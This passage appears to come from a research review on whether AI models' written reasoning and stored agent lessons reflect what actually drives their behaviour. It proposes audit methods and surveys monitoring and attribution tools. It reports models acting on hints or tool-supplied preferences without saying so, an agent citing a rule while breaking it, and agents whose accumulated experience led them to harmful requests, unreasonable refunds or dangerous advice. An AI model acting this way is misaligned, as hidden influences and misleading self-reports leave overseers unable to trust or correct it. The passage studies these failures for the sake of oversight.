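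Many reasoning models write their reasoning separately from the answer the user sees. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where models gave the hinted answer. The words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A lesson writer that received only the visible answers would have found none of these words in two thirds of cases.

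This doesn't mean that the models concealed it, because the questions asked for a single option and the models had little reason to explain their answers. The search also counted common words such as "source" and "evaluation," which can appear for other reasons.

### Hints that arrive through tools

In these tests the hint was part of the question, whereas an agent often gets a lesson by searching its memory. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters how the information reaches the model.

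The researchers asked 15 open-weight models about two-sided issues, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave them evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's preference. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call they had written in advance.

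Let f be the share of answers that match the preference, and v the share of those matching answers where the reasoning states a decision to follow it. Then

unstated adoption = f × (1 − v)

If half the answers match and the reasoning states the decision in 60% of those, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

In all 15 models, v was lower for tool results than for user messages, by 0.08 to 0.77, and lower for raw material than for summaries. Unstated adoption was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for tool results than for user messages. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed this difference in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the narrowing was not an improvement, because it came mostly from a rise in unstated adoption for user messages.

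A stored lesson resembles the plain summary, and a stored trajectory resembles the raw material. If the pattern also holds for memory, an agent's reasoning will be least informative about how it uses trajectories, which seem to affect ExpeL agents more than lessons do.

The largest gaps call for some caution because some matches may be coincidences. Each side of every question was the preferred one in half the tests, so a model that ignored the evidence and picked a side would match the preference about half the time. The match rates, averaged over the models, were between 0.43 and 0.58. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model took a firm position without any evidence, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. OLMo 3.1-32B, the model with the gap of 0.77, seldom matched preferences that came through tools. If some of its matches were coincidences, then in those cases it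 made no decision to follow the preference that could have appeared in its reasoning.

### Editing the reasoning

The editing test compares P(a | q, c) with P(a | q, c′), where a is the answer, q the question, c the model's reasoning and c′ an altered version. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake, reworded it, or replaced it with dots.

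In one of their questions, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model had to find what share of the whole population has at least four. In its reasoning, the model multiplied 0.30 by 0.24 and got the correct answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from there, got 6%, and chose 4.67% from the list of options, so the written reasoning clearly affected its answer.

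On school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra problems. Without reasoning, the model already got 96% of the easiest science questions right, but only 28% of the algebra problems. Rewording the reasoning made little difference. Dots gave no benefit, whereas filler preserved most of the benefit of ReasoningBank's lessons. The model is long out of date, but the contrast between easy and hard questions still helps in interpreting newer results.

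*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) applied the editing test to an agent that used GPT-4o. A second model reversed the logic of the agent's first reasoning step, and the agent continued from the altered step. The final answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of cases on general knowledge, 96% on science and 20% on mathematics. Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning often has no bearing on the answer.

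The figures are inconsistent. The paper describes 500 questions but reports an audit of 30 reasoning traces. A rate of 92% requires at least 12 traces and a rate of 96% requires at least 23, for a total of at least 35, which is more than the 30 audited.

The conclusion is also too strong. The agent wrote new steps after the edit, and Khanzadeh reports that it often noticed the contradiction and corrected it. In one case, the edit made the agent begin by denying that humans cause climate change, but the agent still gave its original answer. If the later steps explained why the premise was false, the written reasoning did lead to the answer. The same problem arises when an agent reads a corrupted lesson and rejects it.

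### From reasoning to decision to action

An agent can also depart from its reasoning either when it decides or when it acts. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examined separately whether an agent's decision follows from its reasoning and whether its action follows from its decision. The agents played poker, and a program calculated a reference move from the chance of winning and the amount needed to stay in the hand.

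The agents nearly always did what they said they would. When they wrote their decision on a labelled line, their action differed from it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a simple program extracted the decision from free text instead, the mismatch appeared to be 22% to 26% for Haiku and Gemini, because the program often counted moves the agent had only considered as decisions.

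The decisions followed less reliably from the reasoning. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the price at 0.167. It wrote out a rule to raise whenever the chance exceeded the price by more than 0.05, then decided only to call because the hand had marginal strength. Cases like this made up a third of Haiku's interpretable errors but only 8% of DeepSeek's. In 217 of its 218 cases, Haiku was more cautious than the rule. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut such cases from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

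The prompt had dictated the wording of that rule, so Haiku was in much the same position as the agents that quoted a user's correction and then broke it. The quoted rule was not the reason for the move, but the remark about marginal strength, which was also in the text, may well have been.

In another comparison, Wang found that adding a rule to the prompt did not reliably bring play closer to the reference. Compared with a plain prompt, agreement rose by 1.5 points for Haiku and 5.2 for DeepSeek but fell by 6.6 for Gemini. These scores don't show whether the agents followed the rule, because an agent could follow it exactly and still be marked wrong. The rule told agents to call or raise whenever their chance of winning exceeded the price, but the reference accepted only a raise unless the two were close.

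### Reasoning that is informative but incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint tests give too bleak a picture, because a short text can't list everything that influenced a computation spread across a whole network. A text that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false.

To test this, they sampled many answers to each question and estimated the chance that, among k answers that followed the hint, at least one would mention it. With a hint from a professor, one small model, Gemma 3 4B, reached about 0.9 at k = 16. They interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness. But if each answer mentions the hint with probability p, the chance is

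1 − (1 − p)^k

which is already 0.89 at k = 16 when p is 0.13. A model could therefore reach that score while omitting the hint seven times out of eight. For small models, the score hardly rose when the hint was in metadata, which Zaman and Srivastava take as evidence that the measure separates incomplete reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A value of p close to zero would produce the same flat line.

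Their other argument is stronger. A hint can affect an answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt x and reasoning c, and let x_h and c_h be the prompt with the hint and the reasoning that it produces. Then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

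Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with no hint. If adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 35%, the direct effect is 25 points. If leaving the hint out but using the reasoning the model wrote with the hint raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points.

In the real experiments with the professor hint, the hint's indirect effect through the reasoning was above zero for all three small models and all three question sets, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. So reasoning can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

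Reasoning can affect a model's answer without giving the real reason for it. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to argue for an answer on grounds of chemistry, and the argument then makes that answer more likely. A reader would wrongly conclude that the chemistry had decided the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can influence choices made during reasoning that still looks plausible. In the terms used for lessons, such text influences behaviour but is inaccurate about causes.

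In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked the more practical question of whether someone who reads the reasoning can still detect what the model is doing. The paper treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. If a model can't complete a calculation without writing it down, the calculation has to appear in the text in some form.

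METR gave models mathematics problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out, such as a note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs where the clue required written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model might have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. A separate model, which saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue, correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs in which the first model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs in which it had not.

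A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* draws the same distinction, arguing that a simple hint needs so little processing that a model can use it without writing anything. The hint's absence from the text is therefore poor evidence about whether a model would leave out a plan that needs many steps.

METR's standard was looser than the one in most hint tests. Reasoning that attributed the numbers to a dream would pass as long as it showed the calculation. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this may have led them to mention clues more often. The models were from 2025 or earlier. Even so, the result supports the rule that written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to reach an answer.

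### Testing a lesson in both directions

A lesson is meant to explain one episode and guide the agent in a later one. The hint test checks the explanation by planting the real reason for an action and seeing whether the lesson mentions it. The editing test, used in the experiments that altered lessons, checks whether the lesson affects what the agent does later.

A lesson can pass one test and fail the other. The rule about skipping the confirmation page fails the hint test because it leaves out the reward for short episodes, but it passes the editing test if later agents follow it. The lesson that correctly identifies the expired session as the cause passes the hint test, but fails the editing test if the agent ignores it. Both tests of a chain of thought concern the same text and the same answer, whereas the tests of a lesson concern two episodes and sometimes two different models, so passing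 one is weak evidence about the other.

Reflections also differ from chain of thought in timing. A model writes its chain of thought before it answers, so it may use the text to reach the answer. An agent writes a reflection after the episode ends, so the reflection can't have produced the actions it explains. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc when the model produces it after the conclusion is already settled. By that definition, every reflection is a post-hoc explanation of the episode, although they note that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

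METR's argument therefore gives no reason to trust the diagnosis in a lesson. A model that can't solve a hard clue without writing has to write out the steps, but it can write a fluent account of a failure without working out the cause.

The argument does apply to the later episode. The booking agent can't guess that the site ends sessions after ten minutes, and the task description doesn't mention it. If the agent plans around that limit from the start, it must have learned of the limit from another source, and an investigator can look for it in the text the agent carried over.

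### The memory store as the only channel

When a model answers a question, the question is still in its prompt alongside the reasoning, so it can affect the answer directly. This happened when the model answered easy science questions correctly whatever the researchers did to the reasoning. Reading the chain of thought will not reveal all of this direct effect.

An earlier episode has no such route if the weights are fixed and the agent carries over nothing except its memory store. Let e be the earlier episode, x the new task, m everything that the software adds to the prompt from the store, and y what the agent does. Then

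P(y | x, m, e) = P(y | x, m)

Once the task and the retrieved text are fixed, the earlier episode has no further effect on the agent's later behaviour. If a lucky success and a careful success left the same text, they would have the same effect. The direct effect is zero because of how the system works, so nobody has to estimate it. Whatever the agent learned from the episode must be in the store in some form.

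Stored lessons have an advantage over chain of thought, because an investigator who saves the store and a log of what the software retrieved has a complete record of what passed between episodes. By replacing the retrieved text, the investigator can also measure the whole effect of past experience, whereas editing a chain of thought measures only the effects that pass through the written reasoning.

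The record is complete, but its effect on the agent may not match its stated meaning. The record also includes headings, the order and number of entries, and any instruction to discuss them, and the filler experiment suggested that these may matter more than the advice. The wording of a lesson may matter too. Lanham and colleagues reworded models' reasoning to check whether the models were passing information through their phrasing, and found little sign of it. Researchers could test lessons the same way, by having another model reword a lesson without changing its meaning and checking whether the agent's behaviour stays the same.

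An episode can also affect what an agent does by removing text from its memory. Reflexion's memory was short, so each new reflection could push out an old one. Suppose the booking agent adds a note about the date, and this pushes out its useful note about the cost code. The agent may then start to fail, and nothing in the new note would explain why. The effect still passes through m, but seeing it would require comparing the old and new prompts.

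The store also doesn't show where a lesson's diagnosis came from. The equation covers only what happens after the lesson is stored, so it doesn't guarantee that the lesson correctly explains the first episode.

### Stored trajectories and changed surroundings

Many memory systems store trajectories as well as lessons. Earlier episodes can still affect later ones only through the memory store, but the lesson is no longer the only part of it that can carry their influence. This again resembles chain of thought, because the agent can act on the trajectory without relying on the lesson, just as a model can answer a question without relying on its written reasoning.

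Suppose the booking agent stores its lesson about double-checking the date together with the trajectory of a later, successful booking, in which it happened to look up the cost code before opening the form. On the next task, the agent copies that order and succeeds. Someone who read only the lesson would attribute the success to the date check. To measure the effects of the lesson and the trajectory separately, a researcher could replace the lesson and keep the trajectory, then do the reverse. The two effects may not add up to their combined effect, because the agent may need the trajectory to make sense of the lesson.

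An agent can also leave changes in its surroundings. If s is the state of the files, accounts and tools that the agent finds at the start of the next episode, the equation becomes

P(y | x, m, s, e) = P(y | x, m, s)

Suppose the booking agent saved the cost code in its account on the booking site. The next booking would still take only two minutes if an investigator deleted every lesson from the memory store, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the agent had learned nothing from experience.

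Reflexion resets the environment before each attempt, so changes made to it in one attempt can't affect the next. Coding agents usually work on the same project from one session to the next, so an edited configuration file or a new test script can affect later work without entering the memory store. An investigator would need to save those files along with the store, or restore them before rerunning the task.

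### Reflections trained into the weights

The equation also fails if developers train the model on what the agent writes. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (September 2026) tests this directly. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, attempts a programming problem, sees the available feedback and writes an explanation of its attempt. The researchers then train it to predict the words of that explanation:

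loss = −(1/T) × Σ log π_θ(y_j | h, y_<j)

Here h is the record of the attempt, y_j is the explanation's j-th token, y_<j is the part before it, and T is the total number of explanation tokens in the training batch. The loss counts only the explanation. The actions in h are context, so training never directly rewards the model for repeating or avoiding them. Later attempts include no stored explanation, so any effect on them has to come through θ.

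After 20 rounds of training, the model solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.2%. GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, reached 48.0% after 40 rounds. The difference is six problems out of 500, too few to rank the methods. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the model started at 23.9%, and its final score is 26.8% in the paper's abstract but 29.0% in the main text.

The content of the explanations also affected behaviour. When the researchers asked the model to explain how it could have solved a problem more directly, its later attempts used 13.1% fewer turns than those of a model trained with the usual prompt, even though nothing in the training penalized long attempts.

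None of this shows that the explanations were accurate. The model scored the same 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified when it wrote its explanations without being told whether the attempt had succeeded. The researchers suggest that the results of the agent's own tests gave it enough information. Someone could test whether accuracy matters by training one copy of the model on correct explanations and another on plausible but false ones for the same attempts.

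The researchers warn that these explanations can reinforce mistakes, and they caution against treating them as faithful accounts of the model's internal reasoning. If developers keep the explanations, an auditor can see what the model trained on but not what it learned. Deleting a false explanation after training would not remove its effect, because the model does not read the text on later attempts. To remove it, the developers would have to restore an earlier version of the weights or retrain the model.

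## How to audit what experience taught an agent

If developers don't retrain an agent and reset its surroundings between episodes, whatever it learned from experience must be in its memory store. The obvious way to audit the agent is to read the store, but this is hard when the store is long. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for people to manage a coding agent's memory, with 44 participants using each. Participants who shared a plain text file with the agent had the least accurate picture of what the agent remembered, scoring 76% on average, even though they could open the file at any time. Those who saw an automatic summary scored 87%, and those who used the researchers' own system, MemoSync, scored 94%.

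An agent's experience can change its behaviour in ways that none of its lessons mention, so even someone who reads the whole store carefully could miss those changes.

### Harmful behaviour from harmless experience

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent worked on the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies, but only 54.4% with them in its prompt. The share of requests that produced a successful attack rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Because the strategies came from fixing ordinary bugs, searching them for dangerous advice would probably have turned up nothing.

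In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained records of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, in line with what had succeeded in its records. Seven models given these records chose an action that harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the records. The result shows that such records can easily mislead an agent, but the researchers designed the cases to make a bad shortcut look successful, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary memories mislead agents.

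Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. The researchers inferred from this that it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings. Their explanation is plausible, but they reached it the same way an agent does when it reflects on a failure, by inferring a cause from a record of what happened.

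Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules helped only partly. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and harmful choices in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues studied the effects of harmless experience more systematically. Agents running on seven models gathered experience from benign web and household tasks, then received harmful requests. When the experience came from a fixed set of past tasks, the agents carried out a larger share of the harmful requests in all 21 comparisons, with increases of 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

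A longer prompt can change an agent's behaviour, so the researchers also replaced the experience with an equal length of extra system instructions. The table shows how often agents that kept adding to their memory carried out harmful requests in a web browser.

| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
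| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone therefore explains little of the increase. But this control left the memory slot empty, so it can't show whether the increase comes from what the lessons say or from having memory entries to discuss. In the same group's earlier experiments, meaningless filler in that slot preserved most of the benefit of ReasoningBank's lessons. Nobody seems to have tested whether filler also preserves the harm.

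Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the experience supplied either a routine for completing tasks, such as opening a container and placing an object inside, or an action that is usually harmless but was dangerous in that setting, such as lighting something. In other cases, the experience had only taught the agent to format its output correctly, so it could now complete a harmful task that it had previously failed to carry out. These formatting cases made up 18% to 39% of the unsafe changes in the household tasks, so part of the measured loss of safety there reflects greater competence, not less caution.

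GPT-4o also behaved less safely when it retrieved more lessons at a time, even though each lesson was harmless. An auditor who approved lessons one by one could therefore approve a set that makes the agent less safe. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm, but the agent then completed fewer legitimate tasks.

### The audit step by step

An auditor has to test the lessons as well as read them. The table shows five steps applied to the booking agent's lesson, "The form did not go through. Always double-check the date."

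| Step | For the booking lesson | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Link the lesson to the steps it rests on | Find the episode, the date entry and the failed submission | None by itself, but the next two steps need it |
| Check its factual claims against the log | The form did fail to go through | Is it accurate about events? |
| Rerun the episode with the named cause changed | Double-check the date but keep the eleven-minute delay, and the booking still fails | Is it accurate about causes? |
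| Delete or reverse the lesson and compare later actions | See whether the agent still rereads the date | Does it influence later behaviour? |
| Delete lessons in groups | Remove it together with "Review every field before submitting" | Does it influence behaviour when another lesson can take its place? |

The link in the first step has to point to specific actions. A record of the session in which a lesson was written narrows the search, but the session may contain hundreds of actions. A merged lesson needs links to all its source episodes, and a rewritten one also needs links to its earlier versions. If the links are missing, an auditor can search for an episode that fits the lesson, but a good fit doesn't prove that the lesson came from that episode. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) propose storing each explanation of an agent's behaviour with its supporting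 evidence and the results of any checks, a format that would also suit lessons.

In the second step, the auditor splits the lesson into separate claims and marks each one as supported by the log, contradicted by it or absent from it. Software can match quotations and error messages, much as in log-based failure extraction. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that an agent's written reasoning is a self-report, so the auditor should compare each stated intention with the action that followed and its result. In their study, a judge model looked for mistakes in the log without knowing whether the run had succeeded. This precaution is also useful for auditing lessons, because a reviewer who knows that a run failed may see errors in harmless steps.

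Their results also show why an audit needs more than the log. Inconsistent tracking of the task's state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs, and they report that it reduces the chance of success by 49%. But these figures come from comparing finished runs, so a difficult task could have caused both the inconsistent tracking and the failure.

The third step is to change the supposed cause and keep everything else the same. To test the explanation for the refunds, a researcher could restore the customer-service agent's memory as it was at round 50, replace the high rating with a neutral one, and run the agent to round 60 several times. Several more runs with the original rating would show whether the collapse happens again. If it happens only with the high rating, the explanation is probably right.

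This test needs few runs when a cause nearly always produces its effect. If the booking fails in all four runs with the delay and succeeds in all four without it, the probability of such a clean split by chance is 2/70, or about 3%. The auditor must be able to reset the environment between runs, which may not be possible on a live website with other users. A negative result does not rule out a cause. If the session had expired and the cost code was also invalid, the booking would still fail after the auditor corrected only one of the faults, even though both were real causes.

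When a lesson gives a reason for an action, as with the skipped confirmation page, the auditor should remove the stated reason in one set of runs and the suspected real reason in another.

In the fourth step, deleting a lesson shows whether the agent would behave differently without it, and reversing the lesson shows whether its text can change the agent's behaviour at all. If the agent would follow the advice anyway, deleting the lesson changes nothing, but reversing it can reveal that the agent does read it. For example, an agent that always collects the details first may start opening the form first when its lesson says to. If neither change has an effect, the agent may be ignoring the lesson, or it may have noticed that the reversed advice was bad.

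As in the earlier experiments on altered lessons, the auditor also needs two controls: repeated runs with the original lesson, and runs with a neutral entry of the same length.

Testing lessons singly can still miss their influence if one can substitute for another. Let s(L) be how often the agent takes a certain action with the lessons L in its prompt, and suppose that

s(A, B) = s(A) = s(B) = 0.8, and s(none) = 0.3

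Deleting A or B changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the rate by 50 points. The opposite error occurs when the agent needs both lessons, so that

s(A, B) = 0.8, and s(A) = s(B) = s(none) = 0.3

Now deleting either lesson lowers the rate by 50 points. An auditor who added the two effects would get 100 points, twice the effect of the two lessons together.

A binary search can find an influential lesson quickly. The auditor deletes half the store, sees whether the behaviour changes, and keeps dividing the half that matters. With 40 lessons and only one that matters, this takes six rounds. The search can fail if lessons that can substitute for each other fall into different halves, because deleting either half then has no effect. If the behaviour survives with either half alone but disappears with an empty store, each half contains something sufficient to produce it. Lessons can also have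 opposite effects that cancel out, so deleting a group may change nothing even if some lessons in it influence the behaviour.

### How many runs it takes

The usual formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of runs needed in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose that deleting a lesson lowers success from 60% to 50%. Then

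n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385

Testing 40 lessons one at a time takes 385 runs with the full store and another 385 with each lesson removed, or 15,785 runs in total. At the 5% significance level, about two lessons would appear to have an effect even if none did. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 40, which raises the requirement to about 812 runs per condition.

These figures assume that the agent sees the lesson in every run. If the software retrieves it for only one task in ten, a 10-point effect on those tasks becomes a 1-point effect overall, which takes about 100 times as many runs to detect. The auditor should therefore test a lesson only on tasks where the software retrieves it.

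Comparing actions at chosen decision points takes much less compute. The auditor picks a moment when the lesson should matter, restores the prompt as it was then, and asks the model for its next action several times with the lesson and several times without it. For the lesson about collecting details, that moment is just before the agent opens the form.

This takes less compute because each trial is one model call instead of a whole episode. It often needs fewer trials too, because the effect on a single action is often larger than the effect on success. If the lesson raises the chance of the recommended action from 30% to 80%, the formula gives about 12 calls per condition. The formula is rough for such small samples, so 20 would be safer.

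| Test of 40 lessons | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates, one lesson deleted at a time | 41 × 385 | 15,785 episodes |
| The same, corrected for 40 tests | 41 × 812 | 33,292 episodes |
| Next action at one decision point per lesson | 40 × 2 × 20 | 1,600 model calls |

If an episode takes 30 model calls, the 1,600 calls cost about as much as 53 episodes.

The test that uses less compute doesn't show whether a change in action ultimately helps or harms the agent. It also misses delayed effects, which were common in the MemUse study. Testing at a late decision point has the same weakness as using gradient scores from an agent's last step, because the history in the prompt may already reflect the lesson.

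An auditor will also naturally look at the points that the lesson mentions. Someone who reads strategies for fixing bugs is unlikely to check how the agent responds to requests for harmful code. An audit therefore needs some tests unrelated to the lessons, including harmful requests, run with and without the whole store. By the same formula, only about 34 requests per condition would be needed to detect a rise in successful attacks as large as the one Shao and colleagues found.

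A reasonable plan is to test the whole store first, then test each lesson at a decision point, and run full episodes only for lessons that change an action. If five lessons change an action, the plan takes 2,695 full runs: 385 with the store intact, 385 with it empty and 1,925 for the five lessons. That is about a sixth of the full runs needed to test every lesson by its effect on success, but the plan can miss lessons that substitute for one another unless the auditor also deletes lessons in groups.

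### Tools that trace an action to its source

Several recent tools help an auditor decide which lessons to test. In January 2026, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, introduced agentic attribution, which replays the log to the model piece by piece and measures how likely the model finds the action that the agent eventually took. Each piece C_i, such as a message, a retrieved memory or a tool result, gets the score

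g_i = log π_θ(a | C_1, …, C_i) − log π_θ(a | C_1, …, C_(i−1))

where a is the action. A high score means that the action became much more likely when that piece appeared.

The method then ranks the sentences within the highest-scoring pieces by the sum of two numbers. The first is how far the action's log-probability falls when the sentence is removed. The second is how the action's log-probability given only that sentence compares with its log-probability given the whole history up to that point.

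In one test case, an agent instructed to favour extreme frugality advised a user against buying an expensive gaming laptop. The user bought it anyway and reported that it had helped them earn $800. When the user later asked about a $1,000 office chair, the agent recommended it. The method traced the recommendation to the user's report and scored the sentence about the $800 highest.

The scores depend on the order of the pieces. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.2 without any lessons, and 0.8 with either or both of two equivalent lessons. The lesson that appears first scores log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and the other scores zero. Removing one sentence also misses such substitutes, because the other keeps the probability at 0.8. Testing each sentence alone can catch them, but a general rule shown without the task may do little to predict a particular click.

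To validate the method, Qian and colleagues built eight trajectories with Llama-3.1-70B. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to the action, and the researchers kept only those all five had marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was among them 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for removing one sentence at a time. These percentages match 15 and 13 out of 16, a difference of two cases. The five people also judged from the text, so a sentence that looks like a good reason would pass their test even if the agent had acted for another reason, and an auditor needs to detect that error.

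Agentic attribution needs the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which many commercial services don't provide in full. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) avoids this problem by having small open-weight models analyse the log. The method also takes a question from the auditor, because different parts of an action can have different sources. If an agent cancels a flight, for example, its decision to cancel may come from the airline's policy, while the reservation number comes from the customer.

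The small model compares the real action with an alternative that leaves out the part in question. The method then scores each word fragment i in the log by

w_i = a_i × exp(R_i / τ)

where a_i measures how strongly that fragment affects the model's preference for the real action, R_i is its similarity to the auditor's question, and τ sets how much the similarity counts.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about agents' actions. On 1,041 of them, three small models used together found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models they tried. Each small model needed two forward passes and one backward pass through the log, while methods that repeatedly remove parts of the log needed about 41 to 64 forward passes.

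GPT-5.6 proposed the source labels and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the cases they both examined. The researchers state that the method finds the basis for an action in the visible history, not its cause inside the acting model. Their test with open-weight agents supports this distinction, because some small models ranked the sources better than the acting model did, even though they were less likely to choose the same actions. If the labels had captured what caused the acting model's actions, its own scores should probably have had an advantage. The questions cover policies, the origin of details, the spread of failures and unsafe behaviour. An auditor would have to add a new type of question to ask which stored lesson led to an action.

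*StateWise* (October 2026) comes closest to the fourth step of the audit. Before a coding agent takes an action with outside effects, the system removes or changes one stored record at a time and asks the agent to plan again. If the new plan differs in its tool, target, arguments or scope, and not just in its wording, the record counts as decision-critical. The system then checks whether the record is still true by inspecting the project or asking the developer, corrects it if necessary, and has the agent plan once more.

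The researchers tested the whole system on the 150 cases from their comparison of correct, corrupted and missing records, and checked the results against fixed rules.

| Condition | Correct and safe | Tasks with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 0% |
| Corrupted record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted record, repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

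StateWise scored 88.7% on another 150 tasks, which the researchers used to compare it with other methods. These results are stronger evidence than agreement with human readers, because they rest on what the agent did. But they measure how well the system repairs a task, and it could sometimes succeed without identifying the right record. Switching off the search for influential records lowered correct results by 53.3 points, but it also switched off the later repairs, so the drop doesn't isolate the value of the search.

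StateWise also works on records that someone can look up, such as whether a branch of the code is protected. It has no comparable way to verify a lesson like "broad search terms work better." And because it changes one record at a time, it can miss records that substitute for each other.

MemoSync (November 2026) reports on memory use while the agent works. The agent cites memory items in its replies. Afterwards, a separate branch of the same conversation checks the whole exchange against every memory item in the prompt and records whether each one shaped the work, was violated, was not applied, or had no visible effect. MemoSync labels verdicts based on the agent's citations "self-reported" and those from the later check "audit-found."

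The distinction is useful because an agent can cite a rule while breaking it. In the paper's example, the agent cites a rule about calculating an order's total from stored prices but reads the total from the customer's request. In a week-long trial with nine developers, one delegated a task and returned to find that the audit had flagged a rule the agent hadn't followed. The developer said they would otherwise have missed the violation.

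A verdict from an audit is still a model's interpretation of the log. An audit can show that the agent broke a rule about storing prices in cents, because the wrong number is in the log. But the claim that a rule shaped the work is causal, and the agent might have written the same code without the rule. The auditing branch also uses the agent's model and has the same earlier conversation, so it may have the same misunderstandings.

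Zhang and colleagues asked 132 people how far the agent had applied each memory item and compared their answers with a model's rating of the finished code. On a five-point scale, participants' average error was 0.19 with MemoSync, 0.42 with automatic memory and 0.38 with the shared text file. That rating model agreed with human reviewers on 97.5% of a sample of 200 items, but it was separate from the audit built into MemoSync, so this figure doesn't measure the built-in audit's accuracy. The systems differed in many other ways, and the researchers note that they can't tell how much each feature contributed.

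In an audit of lessons, these tools are best at narrowing the search. Only StateWise has so far passed a test in which researchers change the supposed source and check whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

### Keeping the cases beside the lessons

The first three steps of the audit each need the original trajectory, or at least the part a lesson is based on. Developers could go further and use past cases instead of lessons to explain an agent's behaviour. Case-based explanation justifies a decision by pointing to a similar past one, as a lawyer cites a precedent. The booking agent's case would be the log of the failed booking, with the date, the eleven-minute gap and the failed submission.

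A case is useful as evidence because anyone can check the lesson against it, and because it keeps conditions that the lesson left out, such as the maintenance message that made the mobile site a good choice that morning. When somebody later finds out about the session limit, they can use the case to work out a better explanation. In at least some systems, stored trajectories can also influence agents more than lessons do, so a case in the prompt may be closer to what the agent is following.

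But a case doesn't show which of its features mattered. The expensive laptop paid for itself because the user could earn money with it. The office chair was also expensive but wouldn't necessarily help the user earn money, and the record of the laptop purchase doesn't show whether the agent should look for a high price or earning power. Similarly, the customer-service record shows a request, a refund and a high rating, but the customer might have given that rating for a quick or friendly reply rather than the refund.

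The number of possible explanations grows quickly. If a case has n features that may or may not have mattered, there are

2ⁿ − 1

combinations that could account for the result, which is 31 for five features and 1,023 for ten. A lesson picks one of them. It can therefore be wrong in a way that a case can't, but it also gives an auditor something definite to test. A person who reads only the case will still settle on some feature, perhaps without noticing, and nobody can check a choice that nobody has written down.

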